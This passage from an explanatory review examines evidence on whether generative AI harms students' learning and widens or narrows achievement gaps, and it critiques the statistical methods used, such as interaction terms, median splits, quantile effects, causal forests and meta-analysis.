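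By this definition, 58 percent of all AI users were outsourcing at least partly, and 34 percent fully. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the shares were 81 and 50 percent. More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. They got very high homework marks, about what Chinese chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam marks.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as students without AI who spent the same time. Their homework marks were higher, which suggests that they were using AI for homework too. They had not started out as better students, since their exam scores before adopting AI were close to average. Students who outsourced generally had earlier scores similar to those of other AI users, and the very fastest had scored somewhat above average, so weak preparation does not explain who outsourced.

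This comparison groups students by what they did after they adopted AI, so it cannot show that spending less time on homework caused their exam scores to fall. Students saved about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20 percent drop in scores. Strömberg and colleagues point out that homework is a form of practice testing, which psychologists have found to be one of the most effective ways to study. They also suspect that students who outsourced their weekend assignments outsourced smaller tasks during the week.

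Outsourcing also makes homework marks a poor guide to who needs help. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to do worse in exams.

Readers of the study disagree about what the remaining students show. In *the 50 percent problem* (2026), Benjamin Riley quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do at least as well as other students after controlling for study time. Riley replies that this control erases the main finding. Richards's comparison suggests that students can learn as much from an hour of homework with AI as from an hour without it. But if AI leads most students to spend less time on homework, that reduction is part of AI's effect, and a parent or school would want to count it.

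Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users averaged 75 minutes or more on their homework, each in a single month. After more than five months of use, only four spent longer than 65 minutes. Riley's title is based on the claim that about half of all students fully outsourced their homework, but the study's figure is half of those who had used AI for more than five months.

### Doubts about the estimates

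Students reported from memory when they started using AI. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the reported dates were too late, exam scores would have started to fall before those dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did, but would not change its final size.

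Some students may also have hidden their AI use. In earlier research by Rismanchian and colleagues on 70 American undergraduates, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. If some of the students counted as non-users in China were hiding their use, the estimated harm would be too small. Few of them can have been heavy users, because the non-users' average homework time stayed at about 64 minutes.

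A more serious doubt is that students chose when to start using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of children whose parents leave to work elsewhere. These children tend to fall behind at school, and they might also turn to AI because nobody is at home to help. AI would then appear to cause losses that came from the parents' absence. Higher homework marks would not rule this out, because a student struggling for other reasons could still get good marks by using a chatbot.

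Strömberg and colleagues reply that events like these almost never lower scores this much. Over six months, AI users' average exam scores fell by an average of 20 percent of the baseline average, and only five students without AI had a larger drop. Demombynes accepts that other shocks cannot explain the whole decline but thinks they may explain a small part of it. Comparing strong and weak students also requires the parallel-trends assumption to hold within each third of the class, which is stricter than requiring it to hold on average.

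The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, while the average effect in the large education trials that Kraft reviewed was 0.06 SD. One explanation Strömberg and colleagues offer is that they averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out in such an average, so students differ less from one another and the same loss amounts to more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD. They also note that their estimate of 20 percent is close to the 17 percent that Bastani and colleagues found.

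Several months of outsourcing may well do more harm than one session with a chatbot, but the Turkish result does not confirm the size of the Chinese one. Average marks in Turkey were so low that the 17 percent loss amounted to only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the mathematics loss in China.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers at each school set and graded the monthly exams and could have changed them as more students used AI. But there is evidence against this explanation for the losses. AI users still lost about 23 percent on exams that used the same questions across the county, and external committees set and graded the entrance exams. The researchers also found no sign that non-users did worse in classes where more students used AI.

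### Word problems and graphing problems

American data provide a check that does not depend on who chose to use AI. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study compared two kinds of problem rather than comparing students. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. There is much less to copy in a graphing problem, because the student has to read a plot and draw or move a graph on the screen.

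Researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at practice problems made between 2015 and 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on word problems, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same. Over eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to graphing problems by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers think that some students who spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the averages down.

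Rismanchian and colleagues used ALEKS's placement test to check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems. More than 400 American colleges use the test to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others take it alone, and many practise on the platform before taking it again. The results on correct answers come from questions that the software assigned at random in this second attempt.

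| Change for word problems relative to graphing problems, over eleven quarters | Test without supervision | Test under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | −11.6% | No change |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students used to get 80 percent of word problems right, the odds were 4 to 1. A 25 percent fall in the odds brings them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent right. FutureEd reports a drop from about 80 to about 60 percent right, which would be a much larger fall in the odds than the researchers estimated.

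These results are hard to explain without AI. Worse teaching or the after-effects of the pandemic might have made students weaker at word problems, but would not explain why they did better on them when unsupervised. The size of the learning loss is much less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. The researchers also could not see who used AI or follow individual students from practice to test, so the link between faster practice and lower scores holds only for students as a group.

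Rismanchian and colleagues report practice times by age group but not by achievement, so their results can't show whether the learning gap widened or narrowed. Middle-school pupils on ALEKS changed their habits much less than high-school students did, whereas in China students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older ones (24 percent against 17). Supervision may explain both patterns. The American researchers think older students do more of their work unsupervised, while teachers in the Chinese county said their high-school students had more supervised coursework and less freedom to use AI.

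The ALEKS results also raise a problem for software that adapts practice to each student, an approach that seemed to help beginners in Taipei. Such software treats a correct answer as a sign of learning. If a chatbot supplied the answer, the software may move a beginner on to problems that are too hard. The Taipei course made this less likely by blocking copy and paste.

### Who starts sooner and who uses AI more

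The gap can change even if AI affects every user equally, because one group may use it more than the other. The effect on a group's average is the share of its students who use AI multiplied by the average effect on those users. If AI lowers every user's score by 20 points, a group in which everyone uses it loses 20 points on average, and a group in which half the students use it loses 10.

Strömberg and colleagues found only small differences in adoption by earlier achievement. Compared with students in the bottom third, those in the top third were 3 percentage points more likely to have used AI by June 2025, and those in the middle third were 3 points less likely. Suppose that 80 percent of the bottom third and 83 percent of the top third used AI, and that every user lost 20 points. The bottom third would lose 16 points on average and the top third 16.6, so unequal adoption would narrow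 the gap by only 0.6 points.

Based on the losses the researchers estimated for the monthly exams, the bottom third would lose 12.8 points and the top third 19.9. This would narrow the gap by about 7 points, almost entirely because AI did more harm to the strong students who used it, not because more of them used it. If students used AI in a way that raised their scores, the slightly higher rate of use among strong students would widen the gap a little.

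Adoption varied more with family income than with earlier achievement. Compared with students from the poorest households, those from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those from households earning over 30,000 yuan were 7 percentage points more likely. If every user lost 20 points, students in the 5,000 to 10,000 yuan group would lose about 2 points more on average than the poorest students.

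How much students use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Students who reported using it for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. Boys were slightly more likely than girls to have adopted AI (82 percent against 80), but they used it for more hours. Boys' losses exceeded girls' by 3.2 points, and the difference in hours accounts for 2.7 of those points.

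Longer hours could also explain the top third's larger losses, but Strömberg and colleagues do not report hours by earlier achievement. Evidence from American universities does not suggest that stronger students generally use AI more. At Middlebury, students with lower grades were about as likely to use it as other students, and at the University of Maryland, students with the weakest high-school grades tended to use the course assistant more. But both universities supplied the tool, so these results may not show how much students use AI on their own.

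## How researchers test whether an effect differs between students

Most comparisons of stronger and weaker students come from a regression with an interaction term. Researchers write each student's score as a sum:

**score = a + b·AI + c·High + d·(AI × High) + error**

AI is 1 for students with access to generative AI and 0 for the rest. High is 1 for students with high prior knowledge and 0 for those with low. The product AI × High is 1 only for students with both access and high prior knowledge. The error is the difference between a student's score and the average of their group.

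Take the invented students whose gap on a later unaided test grew from 30 to 36 points.

| Group | Sum | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge, no AI | a | 40 |
| Low prior knowledge, AI | a + b | 38 |
| High prior knowledge, no AI | a + c | 70 |
| High prior knowledge, AI | a + b + c + d | 74 |

The averages give a = 40, b = −2, c = 30 and d = 6. AI lowers the low group's scores by 2 points (b) and raises the high group's by 4 (b + d). The gap between the groups is 30 points without AI (c), and AI widens it by 6 (d). If the two groups are equally large, AI raises scores by one point on average, but readers can easily mistake b for this average effect.

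Lehmann and colleagues print a table of this kind for their Python experiments. The estimates are 0.043 for access to AI (b), 2.784 for a pre-test score above the median (c), and 2.528 for the product of the two (d). The effect on stronger students has no row of its own and is the sum of b and d. The number in brackets after each estimate is its *standard error*, roughly how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new students. For d it is 1.142, so the range within about two standard errors of the estimate is 0.3 to 4.8 questions. Stars mark small p-values. The three stars beside c mean only that stronger students scored higher without AI, because c doesn't measure the effect of AI.

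Cruces and colleagues make it easier to judge whether the effect differs between groups by plotting the effect on less educated people, the effect on more educated people and the difference between them, each with its margin of error. They also repeat the analysis separately for each round of grading to check that the result doesn't depend on one set of marks.

The regression assumes that, within each group, students with and without AI would have had the same average score if none of them had used it. Randomly assigning students to use AI makes this assumption reasonable. But researchers don't assign prior knowledge at random, so although d shows that the effect is larger for students who know more, the cause may be another difference, such as higher motivation.

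The standard errors also depend on an assumption about how similar students in the same school are. Students in one school share teachers and habits, so a hundred students from two schools give less information than a hundred from fifty. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019), which analysed a programme in 76 schools, allowed for any degree of similarity within a school, because some schools might have run the programme better or had students who were more receptive to it.

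### Using the whole pre-test

A split at the median treats a student one mark above the line like the best in the class, and unlike a student one mark below it. Researchers can avoid this by using the pre-test score itself:

**score = a + b·AI + c·Pre-test + d·(AI × Pre-test) + error**

Now d is the change in AI's effect for each extra pre-test mark. Suppose the pre-test has 20 marks, b is −4 and d is 0.5. AI then lowers the score of a student who got 0 on the pre-test by 4 points, makes no difference to one who got 8, and adds 4 points for one who got 16. Here b is the effect on a student who got 0, and there may be no such student. Researchers therefore often subtract the class average from every pre-test score first. If the average is 10, b becomes +1, the effect on an average student, and d stays the same.

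If pre-test scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with them, splitting students at the median loses as much precision as dropping 36 percent of them. Using the exact scores avoids this loss but assumes that the effect changes with them in a straight line. If AI helped students in the middle most, the best-fitting line could be flat, with d equal to zero, even though the effect differed between students. Researchers can check for this by dividing students into quarters by pre-test score and estimating the effect in each.

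Anand and Idan used the continuous version for both prior knowledge and college grades. They also multiplied together access to ChatGPT, pre-test score and skill at using AI. This *three-way interaction* tests whether d depends on a third characteristic. Its coefficient was positive. The researchers had rescaled the pre-test, apparently so that a higher number meant less knowledge, so the positive sign meant that novices gained more if they were skilled with AI. A positive sign would normally suggest that skill with AI mattered more for people who knew more, so one has to check which end of the scale is high before interpreting it.

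### Comparing points in the distribution

A *quantile treatment effect* shows where in the range of scores a change occurred. Researchers rank students with AI and students without it in separate lists, from lowest to highest score. They then compare the scores at the same points in each list, such as a tenth of the way up and halfway up. This doesn't show which students' scores changed.

| | Without AI | With AI, same order | With AI, new order |
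|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Student B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Student C | 70 | 70 | 45 |

In both AI columns, the scores from lowest to highest are 45, 50 and 70, so both have quantile effects of +15 at the bottom and zero elsewhere. But in one column student A gained 15 points and nobody lost any, while in the other A gained 40 and C lost 25.

The quantile effect at the bottom of the score distribution equals the effect on the students who would have scored lowest without AI only if AI leaves students' ranks unchanged. Even then, the lowest scorers on the final test may not be the students who knew least beforehand. Quantile effects can therefore be used to study the learning gap only if students rank roughly the same on the final test with or without AI, and that ranking roughly matches their ranking by prior knowledge.

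*Verified, not generated* combines quantiles with difference-in-differences. In 2024/25, students received the AI study materials for one half of an economics course, while nobody had received such materials the year before. At each point in the distribution of marks, the researchers took the change between the years in the half with materials and subtracted the change in the other half. The estimated gain was 11 points out of 50 at the 10th percentile, with a margin of error from 5 to 13. It was 5 points at the 20th percentile, which could be chance, and close to zero from the 30th upwards. To get the margins of error, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples from their own students and repeated the calculation on each, a method called the *bootstrap*.

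The paper describes this as a gain for the lowest-attaining students, but the two years had different students and the analysis used no pre-test. In the year without AI materials, marks in the two halves of the course correlated at only 0.28, which means that many students with a low mark in one half did not have one in the other. The result shows that low marks became rarer in the half with AI materials, but it does not show that students with low prior knowledge learned more.

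Researchers can also choose a threshold score and compare the share of students below it. In the half with materials, the number of students below 30 marks fell from 20 of 85 to 9 of 85. In the other half, it rose from 6 to 16. These changes differ by about 25 percentage points. Thresholds suit short tests, which have few possible scores.

Like quantiles, thresholds don't show which students improved. Contractor and Reyes, who used thresholds for a five-question test, could therefore find gains in the middle of the score distribution even though students with the weakest academic records gained least.

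### Letting an algorithm find the groups

The methods described so far test a difference that researchers already had in mind. A large study may also record age, confidence, home language and dozens of other characteristics, and the students who gain most may share an unexpected combination of them. Checking every combination is likely to produce false discoveries, because with so many groups, some will appear to benefit more by chance even if AI helps everyone equally.

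Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the *causal forest* to search for differences in an effect between students and attach margins of error to them. The algorithm divides students by one characteristic, such as whether they scored below 8 on a pre-test, then keeps dividing each group until the groups are small. These divisions form a tree, and the final groups are its leaves. The estimated effect in each leaf is the average score with AI minus the average score without it.

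A single tree can change a lot if a few students in the data are replaced, so the algorithm grows many trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their estimates. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a study of reminders to students about renewing financial aid, used 3,000 trees. To estimate the effect for a given student, the forest compares other students, giving more weight to those who often land in the same leaf as that student.

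An algorithm that uses the same students to choose groups and measure their effects tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. For example, it might single out older students who dislike mathematics because they gained 15 points, even though several of them had just guessed well that day. Their scores would then overstate the effect for other students like them. Wager and Athey therefore require "honest" trees, which use one part of the data to form the groups and another to measure the effects.

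Researchers can check a forecast of exam scores against the actual scores. They can't check a predicted effect of AI this way, because they can't see how the same student would have done on the same test both with and without AI. Causal forests therefore rely on statistical theory for their margins of error.

They also assume *unconfoundedness*, meaning that among students with the same recorded characteristics, who gets AI is unrelated to how well they would do with or without it. And they assume *overlap*, meaning that every kind of student has some chance of getting AI and some chance of not getting it. A randomized experiment meets both conditions by design.

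The clearest use of causal forests to study AI and learning relies on survey data. *生成式人工智能对大学生学业表现的影响* ("The effect of generative AI on university students' academic performance", 2025) applied a *generalized random forest*, the wider family of methods that includes causal forests, to questionnaires from several universities in Hangzhou. It concluded that AI significantly improved performance. But students chose whether to use AI, and the method can adjust only for differences the questionnaire covered.

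Researchers can also restrict a forest to differences related to prior knowledge. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of advanced English classes in schools, let the effect vary only with earlier achievement, grades and courses taken, and used demographic characteristics and school as controls. Each leaf, or final group in a tree, had to contain at least 20 students. With that minimum, a tree could divide the 107 subjects in the larger Python experiment into at most five leaves. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that algorithms may miss real differences when samples are small and there are many characteristics.

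Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, describe a method that randomly splits participants into two halves. Researchers use one half to train any machine-learning algorithm to predict how much each person gains. Because these predictions may be poor, the researchers test them on the other half.

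Researchers first test whether students with larger predicted gains from AI actually gained more. If so, they group students by predicted gain, estimate the actual effect in each group, and compare the characteristics of the groups that gained most and least. Suppose AI raised scores by 8 points in the fifth of students with the largest predicted gains and by 1 point in the fifth with the smallest, and these groups had average pre-test scores of 14 and 6. That would suggest that AI widened the gap, even though the researchers had not set the algorithm to single out prior knowledge.

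A single random split may be unusual, and researchers could keep re-splitting the data until the result supported what they already believed. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many splits, report the median result and adjust the margin of error to account for the splitting. Their method requires random assignment but few assumptions about the algorithm. Researchers do not yet seem to have used it to study AI and learning, where half the sample of an experiment like Middlebury's would be only about a hundred students.

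### Combining studies

A meta-analysis can pool interactions by averaging d across studies, with more weight on more precise estimates, usually in proportion to one divided by the squared standard error. Three results on unaided tests show how this works. The standard errors below come from the published figures, and a positive d means that AI widened the gap.

| Study and grouping | Change in the gap, in SD | Standard error | Share of the weight |
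|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues, by education | −0.10 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot, by earlier grades | −0.09 | 0.09 | 61% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, by pre-test | +0.59 | 0.27 | 6% |

The weighted average, which assumes that all three studies estimate the same change, is −0.05 SD, with a margin of error from −0.18 to +0.08. If that assumption were true, chance would produce results this far apart only about 5 percent of the time. A *random-effects* average allows the true change to vary between studies, which spreads the weight more evenly, and gives +0.03 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.24 to +0.30. Neither figure is a useful estimate of what AI does to the learning gap, because the direction of the average depends on the method and each study defined "stronger" differently.

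Pooling estimates of how an effect differs between subgroups can work well when there are many similar studies. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) examined 2,025 analyses of risk ratios and found that these differences usually varied much less from study to study than overall effects did.

Studies that don't report d may still report the standard deviation of scores with and without AI. The *variability ratio* is the standard deviation with AI divided by the standard deviation without it. If AI raised every score by the same amount, the ratio would be 1. Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, explains that any other true ratio means the effect differs between people, but that a ratio of 1 does not mean the effect is the same for everyone.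 For example, if AI raised one student's score from 40 to 60 and lowered another's from 60 to 40, the ratio would still be 1.

Volkmann also derived limits on how much individual effects can vary. Their standard deviation must lie between the difference and the sum of the standard deviations of scores with and without treatment. In Anand and Idan's experiment, final scores had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points with ChatGPT and 23 without, so the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 3 to 49 points, before allowing for chance. A wider spread of results, like the one among the Boston consultants, also doesn't show who pulled ahead.

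The data for such comparisons already exist. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) pooled 123 estimates of effects on knowledge and skills, and most of the studies it covered reported standard deviations for both groups. The meta-analysis used those standard deviations to estimate an average effect of 0.75 SD.

Meta-analyses more often compare average effects between studies of different kinds of student. This is weaker evidence, because the studies differ in other ways. For example, an experiment in a struggling school, with a teacher present, might find that AI raises the scores of the school's weaker students by 0.5 SD and its stronger students by 0.7 SD. Another experiment, in a selective school with no teacher present, might find gains of 0.1 SD and 0.3 SD. AI widened the gap within both schools, but comparing their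 average gains, 0.6 SD and 0.2 SD, would suggest that it helps weaker students most. The teacher's presence may explain why the averages differ.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 11 estimates from programming courses and found an average effect of 0.14 SD (margin of error −0.18 to 0.47). It attributes 86 percent of the variation between the estimates to real differences rather than chance, which suggests that effects can differ between studies even within a single subject. In some of the studies, students could still use AI during the test, so the average combines performance with and without AI.

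Mathematics has a larger set of studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis updated every two months, and its November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect was 0.52 SD, with 0.83 SD in primary schools and 0.33 SD in secondary schools. This difference doesn't establish that AI helps students more when they know less mathematics, because the effect also varied with the teaching. It was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 SD where it replaced one. The researchers examined each characteristic separately, so if AI supplemented a teacher more often in the primary-school studies, that could explain some of the difference between primary and secondary schools. Only three of the 37 studies had assessed students' general abilities beforehand, too few to test whether the effect varied with them.

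## How these tests can mislead: the main studies re-examined

The evidence that AI widens or narrows learning gaps consists of a few estimates, mostly from small groups of students. The papers report enough figures to check how much these estimates depend on sample size, how researchers grouped students, and the scale they used. These checks are rough because only the researchers have each student's data, but they make several well-known results look much weaker.

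### Too few people

Suppose 800 students take part in an experiment, half with AI and half without. The average effect of AI is the difference between the average scores of the two groups of 400. To find out whether the effect is larger for students with high prior knowledge, researchers estimate one effect from the 400 students who know more and another from the 400 who know less, then subtract. Each of these effects has a standard error about 1.4 times that of the average effect, because it comes from half as many students. Subtracting one from the other multiplies the error by about 1.4 again, so the standard error of the difference, called the interaction, is about twice that of the average effect.

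Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. If AI raises scores by 0.25 SD in the high group and 0.15 SD in the low group, the average effect is 0.20 SD and the interaction is only 0.10 SD. Because the interaction is half the size and has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment needs 16 times as many students to detect the interaction. For an 80 percent chance of detection, that means about 12,500 students, compared with 780 for the average effect. Andrew Gelman set out this arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction than to estimate a main effect* (2018).

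Contractor and Reyes had 211 students. Their average effect on the immediate test was 0.27 SD (p = 0.034), which implies a standard error of about 0.125. The standard error is about twice as large, 0.25, for an estimate from a quarter of the students, and about 0.35 for the difference between two quarters. The estimated effect was 0.34 SD larger in the third quarter by SAT score than in the lowest, a difference of about one standard error. If AI helped both quarters equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. Given the margin of error, the result is compatible with anything from a narrowing of about 0.35 SD to a widening of about 1 SD.

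The true standard errors are probably larger, because the SAT comparison leaves out students who reported no score, so each of its quarters is less than a quarter of the full sample. The paper does not report a test of the difference between quarters, but it does report that women gained 0.46 SD more than men (p = 0.079). That implies a standard error of 0.26, just over the 0.25 expected from doubling 0.125.

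The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two quarters only if the true difference was at least about 1 SD, which is roughly how much the control group's scores rose over the whole study session. Comparing the lowest quarter by college grades with the other three combined uses the data better, but that difference is only about 0.2 SD, with a standard error of 0.29.

Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they do detect. In the Python experiments, Lehmann and colleagues estimated the interaction with a standard error of 1.14 questions, so only an estimate above about 2.2 questions, or half a standard deviation (SD), could be statistically significant. If AI really widened the gap by 0.2 SD, the experiments would have detected it about one time in nine, and the estimate would then have been at least two and a half times the true size. Gelman and Carlin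 (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error.

A few people can also change such a result. In the first Python experiment, six of the 56 subjects with access to AI never used it, yet they improved by 7.8 questions on average, compared with about 5.1 for the other 50. They still belong in the AI group, because removing them would undo the random assignment. But if all six were above the median on the pre-test, they alone added about 0.3 questions to AI's apparent effect on stronger students.

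### Splitting students at the median

Randomly assigned groups can still start out different in any one experiment. In the second Python experiment, subjects with AI had higher and more widely spread pre-test scores (an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 3.9) than those without (2.6 and 2.4). In the first, the average was 3.6 with AI and 3.1 without. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, but they still matter because the pre-test predicts the post-test well, with each extra question solved on the pre-test associated with about 0.77 more on the post-test.

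To estimate the average effect of AI, Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for each participant's exact pre-test score and other background characteristics. In the second experiment, this adjustment cut the AI group's lead on the post-test from 2.0 questions to 1.0. To estimate the interaction, however, they replaced the exact score with whether it was above the median.

This can create an interaction where none exists. Subjects below the median all had very low pre-test scores, so the AI and control groups cannot have differed much there. Scores above the median ranged much more widely. Suppose AI has no effect, and subjects above the median averaged 6.5 on the pre-test in the AI group and 5 in the control group. If each extra correct answer on the pre-test predicts 0.77 more on the post-test, the AI group's upper half would finish about 1.2 questions ahead, while the lower halves would score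 about the same. In a regression that accounts for prior knowledge only with the median split, AI would appear to help students who know more.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the actual 2.53-question interaction could have arisen this way. Across both experiments, the AI group scored about 0.7 questions higher on the pre-test. If half of each group was above the median and the lower halves had the same average pre-test score, the AI group's upper half scored about 1.5 questions higher than the other group's upper half, which would account for 1.1 of the 2.53 questions. If the AI group's lead instead came partly from having more members above the median, it would account for less, perhaps 0.5 questions.

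In the paper's own results, the regression with the split implies that AI raised scores by about 1.3 questions on average, if about half the subjects were above the median. In the regressions with exact scores, the average effect was 0.4 questions in one experiment and 1.0 in the other, or about 0.6 overall. The split therefore seems to have left about 0.7 questions of the AI group's head start in the estimate. If all of that was in the upper half, it would account for 1.4 questions of the interaction.

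Correcting for the imbalance would therefore reduce the interaction to between 1.1 and 2.0 questions, with a standard error of about 1.1. AI would still appear to widen the gap, but the result would probably no longer be statistically significant. The paper's appendix includes several other checks but does not re-estimate the interaction using exact scores. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum and colleagues, 2002) argues that splitting a measured quantity into two groups is rarely justified.

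The same imbalance may help explain why the 2024 version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. That version subtracted pre-test scores from post-test scores, which takes away one correct answer for each extra correct answer on the pre-test. But each extra correct answer on the pre-test predicts only 0.77 more on the post-test, so subtraction makes AI look slightly worse in a group that started ahead. If the AI group's upper half started 1.5 questions ahead, the estimated effect of AI on stronger subjects would be 1.5 questions lower with subtraction than with no adjustment.

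### Holding constant something that AI changed

The evidence that AI harms weaker students comes from holding constant the number of exercises they solved, which AI changed. This adjustment can bias the result, even in a randomized experiment, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*.

In an invented example, AI has no effect on post-test scores. Fast learners solve 18 exercises without AI and 24 with it, and answer 12 post-test questions correctly either way. Slow learners solve 12 exercises without AI and 18 with it, and answer 6 questions correctly either way. If we compare only people who solved 18 exercises, those without AI are fast learners who score 12, and those with AI are slow learners who score 6. AI appears to lower scores by six questions, although everyone knows as much as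 they would have without it.

In the Python experiments, access to AI raised the low group's post-test score by 0.04 questions and the number of exercises they solved by 1.36. Lehmann and colleagues estimated that each exercise solved went with a post-test score 0.733 questions higher. If each extra exercise had added that much, the low group's score would have risen by 0.99 questions (1.36 × 0.733). The reported loss of 0.95 is the difference between this expected gain and the actual gain of 0.04.

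The value of 0.733 is probably too high. Able people solve more exercises and also do better on tests, so part of it reflects their ability rather than what the exercises taught them. The table shows the effect on understanding recalculated for lower values, using the paper's estimates.

| Assumed value of one exercise, in post-test questions | Effect of AI on low group's understanding | Effect on high group's understanding | Difference |
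|---|---|---|---|
| 0.733 (as published) | −0.95 | +0.66 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | −0.63 | +1.27 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | −0.30 | +1.92 | 2.22 |
| 0 | +0.04 | +2.57 | 2.53 |

As the assumed value of the exercises falls, the harm to the low group shrinks and the difference between the groups grows. If the exercises taught nothing, the harm disappears. Conditioning on exercises therefore weakens the evidence that weaker students lose understanding, but does not explain why stronger students seemed to gain more. The imbalance in pre-test scores could still explain part of that larger gain, whatever value is assumed.

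Contractor and Reyes face a similar problem when they compare students who had ChatGPT do the work (automation) with students who asked it to explain (augmentation). Some students in the control group would also have asked for a finished draft, but nobody can tell which ones. The researchers therefore compared the 29 automation users and 43 augmentation users, a few of whom were in both groups, with all 104 control students. Students who ask for explanations may be more interested in the topic, and might have scored higher even without AI.

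### Points, percentages and standard deviations

In the Chinese county, monthly exam scores fell by 24 points for the top third of students and 16 for the bottom third. Strömberg and colleagues describe this as a 50 percent gap between the largest and smallest losses. The scale sets the average score without AI at 100, so one should also compare each group's loss with its own score.

The paper does not give average scores for the thirds, but they can be estimated from its other figures. In September 2022, before students took up AI in large numbers, those who later adopted it scored an average of 99, with a standard deviation of 11.4. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top third averaged about 112 and the bottom third about 87. The top third then lost about 21 percent of its own score and the bottom third about 18 percent. Measured this way, the top third's loss was about a sixth larger,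 not half larger.

The gap would have fallen by a third in points, from about 25 to 17. The change looks much smaller as a ratio, with the top third's average going from 29 percent above the bottom third's to 24 percent above. The spread of exam scores over the whole period was wider, at 14.7 points, and using it instead would make the losses almost equal in proportion, at about 21 and 19 percent. But that spread includes the losses of students who used AI, so the earlier spread is a better guide.

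The problem remains when the eight-point difference is expressed in standard deviations. The difference is about 0.5 SD when divided by the spread over the whole period, but 0.7 SD when divided by the spread in September 2022.

Loftus (1978), in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, showed that some interactions disappear when researchers stretch or compress the measurement scale, while others survive any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. If one group gains and another loses, no such rescaling can make the effects equal. Both Chinese groups lost, so the claim that strong students lost more depends on the scale. It would be safer to say that strong students were not protected, which holds on every scale considered here.

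### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test with a low maximum score can hide gains among strong students, which is called a *ceiling effect*. If AI taught everyone enough to answer two more questions on a five-question test, a student who would have got two right would get four, but one who would have got four could only get five. The gap between their scores would narrow even though both had learned the same amount. A *floor effect* occurs when students who already score close to zero cannot lose many marks.

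The immediate test at Middlebury had five questions, and 10.6 percent of the control group got full marks. This ceiling on scores may help explain why AI hardly changed the share of students with very high scores, and why the estimated effect was largest in the third SAT quarter rather than the top one. If so, AI may have widened the gap more than the test could measure. On the ten-question test a week later, only 1 percent of the control group got full marks. The clearest gain was still in the middle of the range, so the ceiling cannot be the whole explanation.

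The Taipei study may overstate how much personalized practice narrowed the gap, because its exam may have been too easy to measure what experienced students learned. Chung and colleagues left six students with competition-level Python skills out of their comparison because these students had already mastered the material and had little room to improve. The remaining experienced students called themselves intermediate or proficient, and some of them may also have been close to the exam's maximum score. This could partly explain why their estimated gain was only 0.008 SD.

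The Chinese results do not seem to have this problem. In mathematics, for example, scores ranged from 0 to 157 on the scale where 100 is the average. The top third scored about 112 and the bottom third about 71 after its losses, so both groups could have scored higher or lower.

### Noisy pre-tests

A short or badly matched pre-test puts some students in the wrong group. Suppose AI adds 10 points for students who know the subject and nothing for those who don't, and the pre-test misplaces 30 percent of each group. The supposed high group then gains 7 points and the supposed low group gains 3, so the gap appears to widen by 4 points instead of 10.

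This error probably affected the Python experiments, where most subjects were beginners and one lucky answer could move someone across the median. Unlike the imbalance between the groups, it would make the estimated widening too small. The published figures don't show which error was larger. At Middlebury, students averaged about one and a half correct answers on the five baseline questions, so that test could hardly have sorted them by prior knowledge.

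Noise also causes regression to the mean. A control group corrects for this, but in a study that followed only AI users, weak students would appear to catch up even if AI had no effect.
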